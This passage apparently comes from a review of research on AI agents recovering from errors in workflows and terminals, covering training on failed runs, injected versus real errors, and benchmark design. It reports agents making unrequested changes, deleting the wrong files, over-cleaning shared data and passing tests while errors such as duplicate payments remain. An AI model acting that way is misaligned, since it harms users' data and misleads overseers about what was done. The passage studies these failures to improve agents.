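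In the tasks with changing requests, telling agents that something was wrong, or even where, made almost no difference, and they seldom corrected the error. With repair guidance, the number of corrected errors rose from 10 to 70 out of 228 runs, all on errors with a known repair. These results are better evidence of how knowing about an error affects recovery than CUA-Recovery's comparison of aware and unaware runs, because here the researchers decided which agents knew about the error.

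Correcting the error wasn't enough for a full recovery either. Only 37 of the 70 corrected runs also finished the task and left other data intact. Some agents that had corrected an error later undid the correction.

Ordinary task scores would have missed many unrepaired errors. Of the 84 AppWorld runs that passed the original test after an error, 40 left the error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

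In the customer-service tasks, a complete recovery also requires the agent to tell the user about the error, before or after fixing it. In three of the four conditions, the agent already knows about the error.

### Training on failed runs

Hu and colleagues also used agents' failures as training material. They took erroneous states from 377 other workflows and had the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B try to finish each task with a hint. The first hint identified the step that was wrong. If eight attempts failed, the next hint added the evidence contradicting that step, and the last also identified the affected data. If none of the hints worked, a stronger model tried once.

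They kept the first continuation that passed the final check and removed the hint from the training example, so the model learned from examples in which an agent finds and repairs an error that nobody has mentioned. The resulting 8,577 examples averaged 60 steps.

More practice on these workflows might have helped even if it contained no errors, so the researchers tested this by training a second copy of the model on the same amount of text from successful runs. The table shows the results in percent. The first three columns are averages over all depths on the original model's own failures. The last two show Pass@3 from a clean start, on the tasks that supplied the workflows and on Odysseys, a set of live web tasks.

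| Training data | Error awareness | Rubric score | Pass@3 | Source tasks | Odysseys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 24.1 |
| Successful runs | 23.6 | 10.7 | 0.3 | 13.8 | 28.4 |
| Recovered runs | 35.2 | 16.1 | 1.9 | 24.5 | 34.9 |

Training on recovered runs led to larger gains than training on successful runs on every measure. The difference was clearest in awareness, which rose by 15.3 points with recovered runs and 3.7 with successful runs. For partial completion, training on successful runs produced about half the gain that recovered runs did. Complete recovery remained rare, at 1.9%.

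Part of the gain may come from imitating the stronger model, which made 3,350 attempts while the researchers collected the examples. The stronger model produced at most 39% of the examples. Training a version only on the weaker model's own recoveries would show how much imitation contributed.

The trained model also attempted to recover from other agents' failures. When it took over from Kimi-K3, a much stronger model, its Pass@3 was higher than Kimi-K3's own at depth 0 (16.6% against 11.6%) but lower at depth 20 (15.2% against 23.1%).

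### Auditing what a failed attempt left behind

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, for command-line work. They let it attempt tasks, saved the machine's state after each failure, and had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continue from there. The stronger model knew only that the attempt had failed. It also received a recovery protocol with four steps:

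1. Inspect what the failed attempt left, including temporary files, changed settings and running programs, and classify each item as trusted, partially trusted, broken or harmful.
2. Work out from the original instructions what the final result must be, without relying on the failed attempt's assumptions.
3. Decide why the attempt failed, and write a new test that doesn't reuse the old tests or their expected results.
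4. Keep, repair, isolate or discard each leftover.

Suppose a failed attempt left a half-working program, a test with expected answers copied from that program's output, and a server running on the port the task needs. Under the protocol, the agent would repair the program, discard the test and stop the server. The test is the most misleading of the three, because the program passes it even with wrong answers.

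Xie and colleagues filtered out recoveries that failed the task's own check, broke its rules or kept repeating the same failed command, which left about 10,000. They used 6,000 of these to train the small model by imitation, without the detailed protocol, and took the tasks for the next stage from the rest.

In that stage, the model learned by trial and error from its own current failures. When it failed a task, the system could save the history and the state of the machine. The model later made 16 separate attempts to recover from that same point, and each attempt got a score relative to the others:

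advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + δ)

Here δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

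Each round combined eight groups of attempts from a clean start with two groups of recovery attempts. The system used the newest failures first and eventually dropped old ones, since a model that has improved no longer makes some of its earlier mistakes.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the original model solved 20.2% of the tasks. Imitation alone raised this to 25.8%, ordinary trial-and-error training without the branching reached 28.0%, and the full method reached 34.8%. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the gap between the last two results is about six tasks and its size is uncertain. The trained model also beat the original in three other harnesses, by 6.7 to 12.4 percentage points.

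These scores don't measure recovery directly, because every Terminal-Bench task starts in a clean environment. The model also improved from 73.3% to 93.3% on a mathematics competition, AIME 2025, which has no files or programs to repair. Some of the gain must come from better general reasoning. In a separate analysis of errors during the Terminal-Bench runs, the full method led to more recoveries than ordinary training for all five types of error. But the model still recovered from at most 32% of the errors of each type, except for mistaken commands.

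Unlike the model in CUA-Recovery, this model was always told during recovery training that the previous attempt had failed, so it got no direct practice in discovering errors on its own.

In a simpler setting, training on mistakes had a much larger effect. *PivotOPD* (2026) tested models on 72 decisive mistakes in simulated household tasks, with eight attempts from each. The original model recovered in 48 of 576 attempts and the trained one in 419. A model trained with the standard version of the same method recovered in 117.

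### Real and injected errors

Many training sets use errors that researchers inserted. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) describes a typical method. In its example, an agent looks up a customer called Alice, gets her number and should next look up her order. The researchers insert a wrong tool call between the two steps, followed by a remark that corrects it. The right next step is still to look up the order. A model can learn from this to return to its plan, but not to repair damage, because the wrong call caused none.

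Injected errors also tend to differ in kind from agents' own errors. Hu and colleagues compared the root causes of agents' failures in their benchmark with those of errors sampled from two training sets, one of human demonstrations (AgentNet) and one with injected errors (GUI-Reflection). Slips in execution, such as clicking the wrong button, made up 84.3% of the errors in AgentNet and 71.2% in GUI-Reflection, but only 19.1% of the agents' own. Most of the agents' errors were in planning or in reading the situation, such as opening the tax return for the wrong year. In GUI-Reflection, each correction also immediately follows the error, so a model never practises finding an old one.

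Lim and colleagues compared the two kinds of training material, using the same number of examples of each. One set came from UI-Genie, which contains deliberately altered versions of correct actions. The other contained states just after agents' real first errors.

| Training data for Qwen3-VL-4B | Solved from a clean start | Solved after an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| UI-Genie only | 23.1% | 16.9% |
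| Real error states only | 18.5% | 30.8% |
| 40% UI-Genie, 60% states around real errors | 27.7% | 26.2% |

Training on real error states gave the best recovery but slightly worse results from a clean start. The mixture improved both. The percentages are out of 65 tasks, so the gap between 16.9% and 30.8% is nine tasks. The examples also differ in more than whether the error was real. The UI-Genie examples teach a model to reject a bad action before taking it, while the others start after the bad action, and this difference in timing may matter more.

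Reward models score possible actions during training. One trained on UI-Genie's altered actions chose the better of two actions 91.5% of the time on similar data. On 100 pairs of real actions that had led to different success rates on a phone, it chose correctly 52% of the time, which is about chance.

Xie and colleagues list TermiGen, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on handmade errors, at 19.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and their own smaller model at 34.8%. The two models differ in their base model, tasks and training method, so the gap is weak evidence about the errors themselves.

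Injected errors remain useful for measurement because researchers know exactly what went wrong and can run the same task without the fault. *UndoBench* (2026) does this with 36 workflows and 36 faults to measure an agent's ability to recover separately from its ability to do the task. But its faults, such as a lost confirmation after a change, come from outside the agent.

### Leftovers that an agent should not touch

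None of these benchmarks directly tests whether an agent leaves alone a leftover that is dangerous to remove, such as a lock whose program is still running or a stray folder with a link into live data. Agents score points for repairs, so a model trained on such tests could learn to clean up too much.

ReTerm's protocol has the same weakness outside its training environment. Under the protocol, the agent is supposed to isolate or discard harmful leftovers from a failed attempt. This is reasonable on a disposable machine, where everything unexpected comes from that attempt, but on a shared server an unexpected folder may belong to a colleague.

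SecondChance comes closest to the missing test, since it checks whether a recovery has damaged data that must stay intact. But each of its cases contains an error to repair. For the 15 errors that no available tool can fix, the best response is to report the problem, so they don't test whether an agent recognises that a repair is possible but harmful.

Other benchmarks cover neighbouring problems:

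- *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) includes harmless requests that an agent may interpret too broadly, such as "prepare the directory for a clean run".
- *RepoClean* (2026) has 200 tasks in which agents must remove obsolete code from Python projects without breaking anything. The project's developers left the code there, not the agent.
- *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) counts unrequested changes by coding agents, including new files in up to 10.3% of cases on coding tasks. When the task was to delete an irrelevant file, agents sometimes removed the wrong one because they hadn't checked which files the program used. This measures how agents create residue, not how they respond to it later.

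A direct test could use pairs of cases that look the same at first. In one, an agent's interrupted installation has left a stale lock. In the other, the lock has the same name and location, but the installation is still running in the background. The agent can distinguish them only by checking whether the installation is still running. The test would have to count both deleting the live lock and leaving the stale one as errors, because if only wrong deletions counted, an agent that never deletes anything would get a perfect score.

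The researchers could also vary whether the history contains the command that created the lock. If agents deleted the live lock more often when they could see that they had created it, this would show that recognising their own work makes them less careful about checking whether it is still in use.
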